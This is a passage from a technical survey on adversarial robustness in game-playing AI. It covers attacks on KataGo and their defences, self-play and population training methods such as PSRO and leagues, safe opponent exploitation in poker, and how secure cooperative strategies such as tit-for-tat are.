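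A new exploiter that had not seen the intermediate versions still won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. It used just under 5% of the victim's compute. The last exploiter from the nine rounds used 26%, and its win rate fell much less as search increased. The defended program had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended program it started from when both used 4,096 visits.

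Most of the successful attacks were variations on the cyclic attack. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but the program seemed to learn each one separately. Attack training also took 18 times as much compute as defence training, which limited how many variations the program could train against.

The third defence changed the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suspected that the network had learned a local rule for judging groups of stones that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that, with 32,768 visits, it played at the level of top humans.

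Wang's exploiter had not been trained against the transformer program but won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the vulnerability, or at least not the only one. Unlike the other attacks, this one needed a large amount of compute relative to its victim. Retraining the exploiter took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer program.

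| Victim | Exploiter | Victim's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's compute as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, non-cyclic | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
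| After nine rounds | Fresh | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Three standards of robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness. A program that loses 4% of its games to a very weak player can count as robust under one definition but not under another.

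A program is human-robust if no opponent in a given set can bring it to a point where a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions and do substantially better. The person must do so consistently and intentionally, not by luck. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't have to predict when the program will go wrong. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur could avoid their losing blunders virtually every time.

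Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an exploiter that wins a chosen share of games without using more compute per move than its victim. Experiments can only give upper limits, since someone may find an attack that needs less compute. For a 50% win rate, the compute used to train the program itself is one such limit, because a copy would win half its games against the original. The fresh exploiter shows that the nine-round program is weak by this measure at 512 visits.

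Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's win rate against an exploiter rises when the program gets more compute per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. By this measure, the nine-round program does well against the fresh exploiter, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program got eight times as much search. But sixteen times as much search only reduced the last exploiter's win rate from 59% to 42%.

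The 42% loss rate also shows that shortfall can miss a failure by the human standard. It puts no positive lower bound on shortfall, since even a maximin policy may lose that often to a strong opponent. But amateurs can beat this exploiter by avoiding the program's blunders, so the program still fails the human standard.

A brief search for Go experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that confirm or overturn these results. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from December 2025, still cites the original attack on KataGo and its win rate of over 97%.

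### Why self-play leaves weaknesses

In its simplest form, self-play trains each new policy to beat the current one:

$$\pi_{t+1}\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\,u(\pi,\pi_t).$$

A maximin policy instead maximises $\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$, its payoff against the worst of all possible opponents. Self-play reduces a policy's losses against the opponents it meets during training.

This matters most when both sides have the same weakness. If a Go program misjudges ring-shaped groups, so does the copy it plays against. Because neither tends to build such groups to exploit the mistake, it rarely leads to a loss. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the cyclic weakness, because playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They didn't test this by training a strong Go program another way, and they leave open whether the weakness comes from deep learning in general.

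Self-play can also cycle through policies without making the player more secure. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player might switch from always throwing rock to always throwing paper, then scissors, then rock again, with each policy beating the last. Czempin and Gleave point out that training can also fail in games without such cycles, because the learning algorithm may get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, or the network may be unable to represent the best policy.

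### Training against a growing population

Several remedies replace the single current opponent with a population of policies. They repeat the same steps:

1. Choose a mixture of the policies in the opponent's population.
2. Train a new policy to be a best response to that mixture.
3. Add the new policy to its own side's population, then do the same for the other side.

The methods differ mainly in the mixture. Ding's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes three versions. Self-play puts all the weight on the newest policy. Fictitious self-play gives every policy in the population equal weight. Double oracle makes the policies play each other, puts their average results in a matrix, and uses an equilibrium of that matrix game as the mixture. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply double oracle to large games by training the best responses with deep reinforcement learning.

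The differences are easy to see in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players share one population, which starts with only "always rock". The table shows the shortfall of each method's mixture as the population grows. Ties between best responses are broken in favor of a throw not yet in the population.

| Policies in the population | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
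| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | finished |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | finished |

When the population contains only rock and paper, double oracle puts all its weight on paper, since paper beats rock. It then adds scissors, the best response to paper. The equilibrium mixture now plays all three throws equally often, and no new policy can beat it.

If neither side's exact best response improves on the value of the small matrix game, the two mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game, and in a two-player zero-sum game they are also maximin. Double oracle eventually reaches this point if the game has finitely many deterministic policies, but it may have to add a huge number of them first. PSRO only approximates best responses, so it may stop while its mixture still has a weakness.

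Playing a mixture over many moves creates another problem. The player draws one policy at the start and keeps it, so the opponent can work out from its moves which one it is. If the mixture gives policy $i$ a weight of $\rho_i$, its weight after the moves $a_1,\ldots,a_t$ in states $s_1,\ldots,s_t$ is proportional to

$$\rho_i\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi_i(a_k\mid s_k).$$

Suppose a player picks "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors" with equal probability and repeats it for 1,000 rounds. The first round is fair, but an opponent who remembers it can win the other 999. An exploiter without memory would average zero and miss the weakness. The exact best-response calculation in Ding's thesis therefore accounts for the whole history of play.

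Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler population method that trains one policy against many opponents at once. They used Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. After 25 million steps of ordinary self-play, exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform the learned policies, although some resisted attack. Policies trained against 20 to 80 opponents took longer to exploit, and larger populations gave more protection. However, training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as many steps in total as training the main policy alone.

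In the other game, exploiters did no better against the population-trained policy than self-play had done, even with twice its training steps. Training against more than two opponents brought no significant further gain. Both games are small, and the attacks used a single learning algorithm, so the results show that population training makes policies harder to exploit but don't establish that they are secure.

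### Leagues and dedicated exploiters

A league is a population of policies with different roles. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, describe the version that AlphaStar used to learn the video game StarCraft II. The main agent is the policy its developers want to make strong. It trains mostly against its own past versions, with more games against the ones that beat it most often. Main exploiters train only against the latest main agent. Once an exploiter learns to beat the main agent, the league adds it to the main agent's opponents. League exploiters train against the whole history of the league to find weaknesses that many policies share.

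A league thus resembles the nine-round contest that Tseng's team ran, but with several attackers at once. League training can take a lot of computing power. AlphaStar trained for 44 days on about 3,000 graphics processors, and a smaller system called TLeague took 57 days on 144. Finding new weaknesses also takes longer as the main agent improves, so exploiter training becomes a bottleneck.

Bairamian and colleagues try to speed it up by giving the exploiter access to the main agent's evaluations. In addition to its normal reward, their exploiter gets credit for reaching states that the main agent considers bad for itself:

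$$r(s,a)-\alpha\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{main}}(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state the main agent faces, $Q_{\text{main}}$ is its estimate of how well it will do, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the extra reward. With this reward, the exploiter no longer has to wait until the end of the game to learn whether an early move was good. It learned faster than a standard exploiter in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a boxing game.

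But the extra reward is only as reliable as the main agent's estimates. An exploiter that relied completely on such estimates did well in tic-tac-toe, where they were exact, but failed to learn Connect Four, where the opponent's estimates came from searching only three moves ahead. The same problem could arise with weaknesses like KataGo's, because the victim rates a losing position as good, so the extra reward would steer the exploiter away from that position. Bairamian and colleagues keep $\alpha$ small and add the reward only to exploiters, so it doesn't distort the main agent's objective.

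### Training directly for equilibrium

Equilibrium-seeking methods build the opponent's best reply into the learning rule. Littman's minimax-Q is an early example. Ding's thesis extends the approach with a second table of values for an exploiter. The first table works as in minimax-Q. The second fixes the player's current policy and values the next state by the opponent's most damaging action against it:

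$$\tilde V(s')=\min_{b}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s')\,\tilde Q(s',a,b).$$

During training, the opponent usually picks the action that, according to the first table, most damages the player's current policy. The program therefore gathers experience where that policy looks weakest. For games small enough to store in tables, versions that explore more systematically provably find an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. The proof doesn't extend to the neural-network version needed for large games.

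DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, instead uses regularisation, an extra term in the learning objective that keeps the two sides' policies from cycling as each adapts to the other. The method scaled to Stratego's game tree, which Tseng and colleagues put at $10^{175}$ times the size of Go's. They suggest both this method and PSRO as possible ways to make Go programs robust, but they tested neither.

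### A direct comparison in Street Fighter

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared five multi-agent training methods on Street Fighter, with both players controlling the same character and seeing only the screen. For each method, they chose the policies with the highest Elo ratings, which estimate strength from results against other players. They froze these policies and trained a new exploiter against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. Where the table has two numbers, the first is for a policy playing on the left of the screen and the second is for one playing on the right.

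| Training method | Highest Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the game's built-in opponent | not reported | 99% / 99% |
| Both sides learn independently | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning, one side much slower | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

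The exploiters beat every method, winning at least 88% of games against each. Li and colleagues call this win rate exploitability, but a secure policy would score about 50%, not zero. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an 88% win rate corresponds to a shortfall of at least 0.76. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently with simple tactics.

The league did produce players that were much stronger in ordinary play. On the left side, its best policy was 600 Elo points above the best one from independent learning, which corresponds to a 97% win rate. But exploiters beat the two policies 94% and 96% of the time, a difference within the variation between training runs. The league had also trained for more than ten times as many steps.

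These attacks only partly test PSRO and fictitious self-play, because the team attacked individual policies and the methods' guarantees apply to a mixture of policies. In rock-paper-scissors, "always paper" loses every round to scissors even though the uniform mixture is secure. The results do show that choosing the highest-rated policy from a population doesn't reliably produce a secure one. Ding's 2026 thesis reprints the figures unchanged, so they don't cover newer methods.

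### Does copying a secure expert help?

A developer might avoid these training problems by copying players whose policies already form an equilibrium. The main difficulty is probably that an opponent can force positions those players never reached, which is how one beat a copied policy in the earlier Connect Four experiment. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) work out when a close copy must have a small Nash gap, which is the most that any one player could gain by deviating from the copied policies.

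If the experts visit every state and the copies match how often the experts take each action in each state, the copies are identical to the experts' policies and the Nash gap is zero. Both conditions are necessary in general. If the experts never visit some state, a deviating player may profit by leading the game to it.

Matching only how often the experts visit each state is not enough either. In a three-state cooperative game, Bergerault and colleagues construct a copy that visits every state exactly as often as the expert does. The expert earns an average of 2/3 per step, but the copy loses 1 per step because it moves between the states differently.

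Real copies are never exact. Let $\varepsilon$ measure the copying error by adding up the differences between the copy's and the expert's action probabilities, averaging over the states the expert visits, and taking the worst player. The paper proves a useful bound when every expert has a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is a best response whatever the others do. With $n$ players and rewards between −1 and 1,

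$$\text{Nash gap}\le\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the expert's policy is dominant, it remains a best response to the imperfect copies, so a player can't gain by deviating to steer the game into unfamiliar situations. Defection is dominant in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but rock-paper-scissors has no dominant strategy.

Even where the bound applies, a useful guarantee can require extremely accurate copying. With two players, an error of 0.01 and $\gamma=0.9$, the Nash gap is at most 4, out of a possible 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound rises to 400, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 200. Lowering the bound to 2 at this $\gamma$ would require an error of 0.00005.

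For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term $\delta(\varepsilon)$ to $2n\varepsilon$. It measures how far a player's best response can move from the expert's policy when the other players' policies contain errors of up to $\varepsilon$. In rock-paper-scissors, if an opponent throws paper even slightly too often, the best response is "always scissors". That policy is 4/3 away from the uniform policy however small the error is, so the bound doesn't approach zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. But a player whose probabilities differ from uniform by a total of $\varepsilon$ can lose at most $\varepsilon$ per round on average. A large bound therefore doesn't show that a copy is insecure, and Bergerault and colleagues don't claim that their bound is tight.

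They also ask how small the Nash gap could be for a given copying error, where the error is measured by how often players take each action in each state. Even if the rules and rewards are fully known, computing this minimum is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which has no known efficient algorithm in general. Computing the gap for a single copy is much easier because it only requires finding a best response for each player.

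## What does a worst-case guarantee cost against ordinary opponents?

A maximin policy ignores how the opponent plays, so the uniform rock-paper-scissors player only breaks even against an opponent who always throws rock. Most opponents are neither perfect nor out to do harm, so one objection to maximin play is that it gives up a lot to prevent a loss that may never come.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how much a worst-case guarantee reduces winnings against ordinary opponents in two-player Texas hold 'em with fixed bet sizes. They typically recorded about five million hands of a program's play, built a model from how often the program took each action, and computed a best response to the model in a simplified version of the game. They compared these responses with CFR5, a program close to equilibrium. Winnings are in thousandths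 of a small bet per hand, so a player who always folds loses 750.

| Opponent | CFR5's winnings | Winnings of the response built for this opponent | The same response's average over all eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 |

CFR5 won less than a twentieth of what could be won from A60. But the response built for A60 lost to each of the other seven programs, by between 305 and 701, while CFR5 won an average of 56 against the same eight opponents. The secure strategy therefore gave up most of the possible winnings against a known weak opponent, but it did better than a best response built for the wrong opponent.

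### The price of risk in rock-paper-scissors

A player can also choose a strategy between these extremes. Suppose the opponent is the earlier lopsided player, who throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best response is "always paper", which earns 0.3 a round on average but loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors. Against the lopsided player, the uniform player earns 0.3 a round less than the best response. This difference is called regret, and some methods minimise it instead of the worst-case loss.

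The simplest compromise is to play "always paper" with probability ε and the uniform policy otherwise. On average, the mixture gains 0.3ε against this opponent and loses ε against one who always throws scissors, a gain of 0.3 per unit of worst-case loss.

The player can get more for the same risk. Let $x$ be a policy's return against "always paper" and $y$ its return against "always scissors". The returns against the three constant throws always add up to zero, so the return against "always rock" is $-x-y$. Against the lopsided opponent, the policy earns

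$$0.5(-x-y)+0.3x+0.2y=-0.2x-0.3y\;\le\;0.5\,\varepsilon,$$

because ε-safety requires $x$ and $y$ to be at least −ε. The policy reaches this bound when both equal −ε, which happens if it throws rock with probability 1/3, paper with 1/3 + ε and scissors with 1/3 − ε. This policy earns 0.5 per unit of shortfall.

The mixture does worse because it uses its whole allowance against scissors and none against paper. The better policy is exposed to both, but the opponent can make only one throw at a time.

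When ε reaches 1/3, the better policy no longer plays scissors. The player can then only move probability from rock to paper, which earns 0.2 per further unit of shortfall.

| Shortfall accepted | Return of the mixture | Return of the best ε-safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2/3 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

### Restricted Nash response

In larger games, ε-safe policies are hard to compute directly, but Johanson and colleagues found a way to obtain them with ordinary equilibrium solvers. They add a hidden coin flip before each hand. With probability $p$, the opponent must follow the model $\mu$ for that hand; otherwise it plays as it likes. The player's strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

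The modified game is still zero-sum, so the response is a maximin policy in it and maximises

$$p\,u(\pi,\mu)+(1-p)\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma).$$

At $p=0$, a restricted Nash response is a maximin policy of the original game, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model. For any $p$ in between, no policy with the same worst-case return can earn more against the model, because such a policy would score higher in this formula. Every restricted Nash response is therefore the best ε-safe response to the model for some ε, which is a theorem in the paper.

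In the rock-paper-scissors example, the player should accept risk only if the gain, weighted by $p$, exceeds the added shortfall, weighted by $1-p$. At first, each unit of added shortfall gains 0.5, so the player stays uniform until $p=2/3$, where $0.5p=1-p$. Between 2/3 and 5/6, the player throws rock one time in three and paper otherwise, and above 5/6 always throws paper. A small change in $p$ can cause a big jump in shortfall, so a developer has to measure the shortfall after choosing $p$.

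In Texas hold 'em, Johanson and colleagues varied $p$ against models of two programs and found similarly shaped curves. Accepting slightly smaller winnings against the model greatly reduced exploitability. Each response took less than a day to compute on a 2007 processor. The curves are for a simplified version of the game with about 6.5 billion states, so exploitability in the full game may differ.

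Outside zero-sum games, capping the shortfall may not restrict the player at all. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, consider an opponent with a punishing move that hurts the player whatever the player does. If that move is equally bad for every policy, all policies have the same worst-case return, so the cap permits a full best response to the prediction. As a second safeguard, Damer and Gini have the player assume that the opponent follows the prediction with probability $w$ and otherwise replies in its own interest. The player maximises its return under that assumption while keeping its shortfall below the cap.

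### Risking only what the player has won

An ε-safe policy can lose ε in every round of a match. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent while keeping their expected payoff over the whole match at or above the security level. According to Jeary and Turrini, the two had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

Their "risk what you've won in expectation" rule keeps a running allowance $k$:

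1. Start with $k=0$.
2. In each round, play the $k$-safe policy that does best against the current model of the opponent.
3. After the opponent makes move $o_t$ against policy $\pi_t$, add $u(\pi_t,o_t)-v$ to $k$.

The allowance never becomes negative, because a $k$-safe policy earns at least $v-k$. It also equals the player's total expected winnings above the security level so far. So after $T$ rounds, the player has earned at least $Tv$ in expectation, whatever the opponent did.

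The allowance $k$ excludes luck in the player's own random choices. If a player who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability wins ten rounds in a row, $k$ is still zero.

The rule can be illustrated by giving the opponent a fourth option, "pass", which pays the player 0.2 whatever the player throws. The player starts with the uniform policy. If the opponent passes, $k$ rises to 0.2, and the player can use the best 0.2-safe policy from the previous example, with probabilities 0.33, 0.53 and 0.13. If the opponent then throws rock, the policy's expected return is 0.4 and $k$ grows to 0.6. If the opponent throws paper or scissors, the expected return is −0.2 and $k$ falls back to zero, so the player loses only the 0.2 gift from the pass.

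A more patient variant plays an equilibrium until $k$ is at least the full shortfall of a best response to the model. "Always paper" has a shortfall of 1, so it would have to wait for five passes before playing that.

Safe exploitation is possible only if the opponent makes mistakes that lower its expected payoff against an equilibrium policy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call an opponent's policy a gift if it makes such mistakes, meaning that it is not a best response to some equilibrium policy of the player. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every throw is a best response to uniform play, so the allowance stays at zero even against an opponent who always throws rock.

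Kuhn poker has gifts, but some weak players never give any. The honest player, who bets or calls only with the king, plays a best response to every equilibrium policy in either seat. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated that an equilibrium policy averages zero against this player over the two seats, while a best response averages 1/4 of a chip a hand. A player who follows Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule can't win any of that. Against a player who folds every hand, even with the king, the equilibrium policy averages 0.14 chips a hand, so the amount the rule allows a player to risk starts to grow.

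In Ganzfried and Sandholm's Kuhn poker experiments, methods that risked what they had gained from an opponent's earlier mistakes earned significantly more than a method that only chose among equilibrium policies. Against strong opponents who adapted, all the safe methods also did better than an unrestricted best response.

An earlier rule by McCracken and Bowling lets the player take risks before receiving any gift. It adds an amount such as $\beta/t$ to the allowance in each round $t$. The total expected loss can't exceed the sum of these amounts, which is about 0.75 points over 1,000 rounds when $\beta=0.1$. The average loss per round approaches zero as the match gets longer, but a finite match can still end below the security level.

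All these rules start from an exact maximin policy, which nobody has for very large games. Jeary and Turrini replace the security level in the rule with the worst-case return of whatever policy the player starts from. Suppose a player starts with the lopsided rock-paper-scissors policy, whose worst-case return is −0.3. The allowance then grows whenever the opponent throws rock or scissors, since only paper brings the player's expected return down to −0.3. This makes it easier to start exploiting the opponent, but the guarantee drops to −0.3 a round.

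### Adjusting to evidence within a fixed budget

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use restricted responses with a $p$ that depends on evidence from the match, a method they call confidence-scheduled restricted responses. The permitted shortfall stays fixed, at 0.15 chips a hand in their main Leduc poker tests.

The program counts how often the opponent checks, calls, raises or folds in 12 types of situation. For each frequency, it keeps a confidence interval that remains valid no matter how often the program recalculates it. A frequency counts as a deviation only when its whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. The model of the opponent then uses the end of the interval nearest the equilibrium, which is the smallest deviation consistent with the data. Against a fixed opponent, under some simplifying assumptions, the chance of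 even one false alarm during the match is at most 5%.

At six points in an 800-hand match, the program computes restricted responses to this model, with $p$ between 0 and 0.9. Before using a response, it finds the exact worst opponent for the complete policy. If the shortfall exceeds the budget, the program discards that response and keeps one with a lower $p$. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it can't make the shortfall exceed the budget. The remaining uncertainty is a small error in the computed security level.

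Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and half made small deviations throughout the game. Gains are in chips per hand above the security level, averaged over the last fifth of the match.

| Method | Average gain | Largest shortfall of any policy used |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
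| Confidence-scheduled responses | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted responses with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Equilibrium until the evidence is conclusive, then a full best response | 0.034 | not certified |

The second row is the poker version of mixing uniform play with "always paper". It used the same model as the scheduled method and earned about the same, but its shortfall was almost 14 times as large. Fixing $p$ at 0.5 worked nearly as well as adjusting it, so most of the benefit in this test came from using restricted responses. But a fixed $p$ doesn't enforce a budget, and in a smaller test with $p=0.7$, the shortfall rose to 0.248.

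The scheduled method still won only 18% of what a player who knew each opponent's policy could have won, partly because it had too little evidence. Detecting a shift in a frequency from 0.10 to 0.28 takes around 1,000 observations, but 800 hands gave only 40 to 155 for each type of situation. In tests with a different type of confidence interval, the method exploited one of the 12 opponents with small deviations after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc poker, it won nothing from three opponents who could have been beaten for at least 1.30 chips a hand, because their mistakes came up too rarely to confirm.

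The scripted opponents may also have been easier targets than ordinary learned ones. In Liar's Dice, Li and Huang tried 12 opponents made by stopping a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm at different stages. The gain averaged 0.0065 a hand, although it was positive against 11 of them.

### Learning to exploit without a budget

AlphaExploitem, a poker program by Murgoci and colleagues, processes the current hand with one part of its network and all earlier hands against the same opponent with a transformer. It has no explicit model of its opponent and no limit on shortfall. It trained against a league of strong past versions of itself, a wider collection of past versions, and hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises.

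In Leduc poker, Murgoci and colleagues tested the network against eight weak players from its training and 12 new ones, and also ran it with the record of earlier hands hidden. The figures are average winnings in big blinds per hand.

| Player | Against 8 familiar opponents | Against 12 new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
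| AlphaExploitem without earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0.41 | 0.53 |

AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as the equilibrium policy from both groups. Without the record, it did no better than the equilibrium policy against new opponents, so its advantage against them came from what it had observed during the match.

Murgoci and colleagues also matched AlphaExploitem against an equilibrium policy, and it came close to breaking even. They conclude that it exploits weak players without losing performance against equilibrium opponents. Nearly breaking even doesn't establish that it is secure, because an equilibrium policy isn't designed to exploit weaknesses. In their own calculations for Kuhn poker, two players break even against an equilibrium policy but lose a quarter of a chip per hand to a best response. They did not compute AlphaExploitem's worst-case return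 or train an exploiter against it.

### Opponents who feign weakness

An opponent can play badly on purpose, wait for the player to adapt, and then attack the adapted policy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) treats this deception as a separate problem from an inaccurate model of the opponent, and says that most earlier methods handle only one of the two.

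Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the opponent must give up expected winnings before it can gain anything from deception. In the game with the "pass" option, it can win back the 0.2 it gave away, but no more. If it feigns a weakness that doesn't lower its expected payoff against equilibrium play, such as throwing rock every time, the player doesn't react and the opponent gains nothing.

A statistical guarantee can be weaker than a worst-case one. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a player that models its opponent as a set of policies that very probably includes the true one, and so keeps its expected payoff above the minimax payoff with high probability. If the opponent changes policy after the player forms this set, the set may not contain the new policy, and the guarantee may no longer hold.

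Li and Huang's budget applies even to an opponent who knows the program's policy and internal state, but it allows a loss in every hand. At the full 0.15 chips a hand, an opponent could win 120 chips over 800 hands. Li and Huang tested an opponent who showed a strong deviation, waited for the program to raise $p$, and then played a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand. Without the budget, the same program lost 1.25 a hand, and more than 3 in some hands.

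In 36,000 hands across three games and three kinds of adaptive opponent, the expected loss never exceeded the computed limit by more than a small numerical tolerance. This mainly confirms that the code works, since the limit already assumes the worst possible opponent. The calculation needs a game small enough to search completely, so the method doesn't yet extend to full-sized poker.

AlphaExploitem has played against opponents whose play changes. It trained against past versions of itself that also read the record, and one of its Kuhn poker tests used a player who switched every 50 hands between a fixed aggressive style and always folding. But that player switched on a schedule, regardless of what AlphaExploitem did. A direct test would train an exploiter with memory and reward it for its total winnings over the match, so that it could learn to lose early hands if this made later ones more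 profitable.

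## Can a policy cooperate and still be secure?

A policy can't cooperate and still be secure in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because only a player who always defects has a shortfall of zero. Over 100 rounds, the security level is still 1/4 point per round, or 25 points in total. But repetition lets a player respond to its partner's earlier moves, which makes cooperation much less risky.

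### Tit-for-tat over 100 rounds

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It did well in the tournaments of computer programs that Robert Axelrod published in 1980. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) says it succeeds partly because opponents can hardly exploit it.

| Policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Return with a copy of itself | Worst-case return | Shortfall |
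|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 75 | 24.75 | 0.25 |
| Always cooperate | 75 | 0 | 25 |

Against an opponent who always defects, tit-for-tat gets nothing in the first round and 1/4 in each of the other 99. No opponent can make it score less. To cheat tit-for-tat a second time, an opponent must first cooperate, which gives tit-for-tat at least 3/4 in that round. That is at least 1/2 above the security level, while being cheated leaves it only 1/4 below. The same argument gives a worst case of 24.75 in the Stag Hunt, where two tit-for-tat players get 100 each.

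A player loses a quarter point by cooperating first. Suppose its partner defects until it sees the player cooperate. Until then, the player can't distinguish this partner from one that always defects. If the player's policy is ε-safe over the whole match, it can lose at most ε on average to a partner that always defects. It loses 1/4 each time it cooperates with such a partner, so it can cooperate at most 4ε times on average, and the chance that it ever cooperates is at most 4ε. With ε = 0.01, the player and the partner waiting for it to cooperate both defect for the whole match at least 96% of the time, however long the match lasts. To be sure of starting cooperation, a player has to accept a shortfall of at least 0.25.

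### Unbeatable is not the same as secure

Duersch and colleagues study how far an opponent can outscore tit-for-tat, rather than how little tit-for-tat can earn. They prove that the opponent's lead never exceeds the largest payoff gap possible in a single round if and only if the game is an exact potential game. In such a game, a single function gives the change in either player's payoff when that player switches actions. Every symmetric game with two players and two actions qualifies. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't, and an opponent can beat tit-for-tat in every round after the first by always throwing whatever beats its own last throw. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) adds that in symmetric potential games tit-for-tat forces both players' long-run average payoffs to be equal, so it can't win in the long run either.

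A policy can be unbeatable in this sense and still have an enormous shortfall. Duersch and colleagues use the game of Chicken as an example:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player who always swerves gets at least 1 point a round, which is the security level. Suppose a tit-for-tat player starts by swerving in a 100-round game against an opponent who always goes straight. It gets 1 point in the first round and then copies the opponent, so both get nothing in the other 99. The opponent finishes only 3 points ahead, but tit-for-tat has earned 1 point when always swerving would have guaranteed 100.

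Tit-for-tat is nearly secure in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting both punishes the partner and protects the player. In Chicken, going straight punishes the partner but risks a crash if the partner goes straight too.

### The harshest punishment

Punishment also makes cooperation stable between self-interested players. The general result is the folk theorem, which *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) takes as its starting point. According to the theorem, if a pattern of play gives each player an average payoff of at least its minimax value, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces the same average payoffs, provided that the players care enough about future rounds.

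A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it plays its best reply. In the equilibrium, both players follow the agreed pattern, and if one deviates, the other switches to the policy that holds the deviator to its minimax value. No harsher lasting punishment is possible, because the deviator can always get that much. With two players, this value equals the security level by the minimax theorem. With more players who randomise independently, it can be higher, as in the penny game, where it was −1/4 and the security level was −1/2.

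In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let $\gamma$ be the chance that the game continues after each round. A player who cheats gets 1 now and 1/4 in every later round, compared with 3/4 in every round for cooperating. Cooperation pays at least as well if

$$\frac{3/4}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;1+\frac{\gamma/4}{1-\gamma},$$

which is true when $\gamma$ is at least 1/3. If both players know which round is the last, the threat unravels. Both defect in the last round whatever happened before, so there is nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Tit-for-tat's worst-case return doesn't depend on this argument, because it holds whatever the partner's reasons for defecting.

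The folk theorem also permits very unequal bargains. One player could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, giving them average payoffs of 3/8 and 7/8. Both exceed 1/4, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain this pattern. A security guarantee is therefore a poor predictor of how well a player will do in bargaining.

### What should a learning algorithm guarantee?

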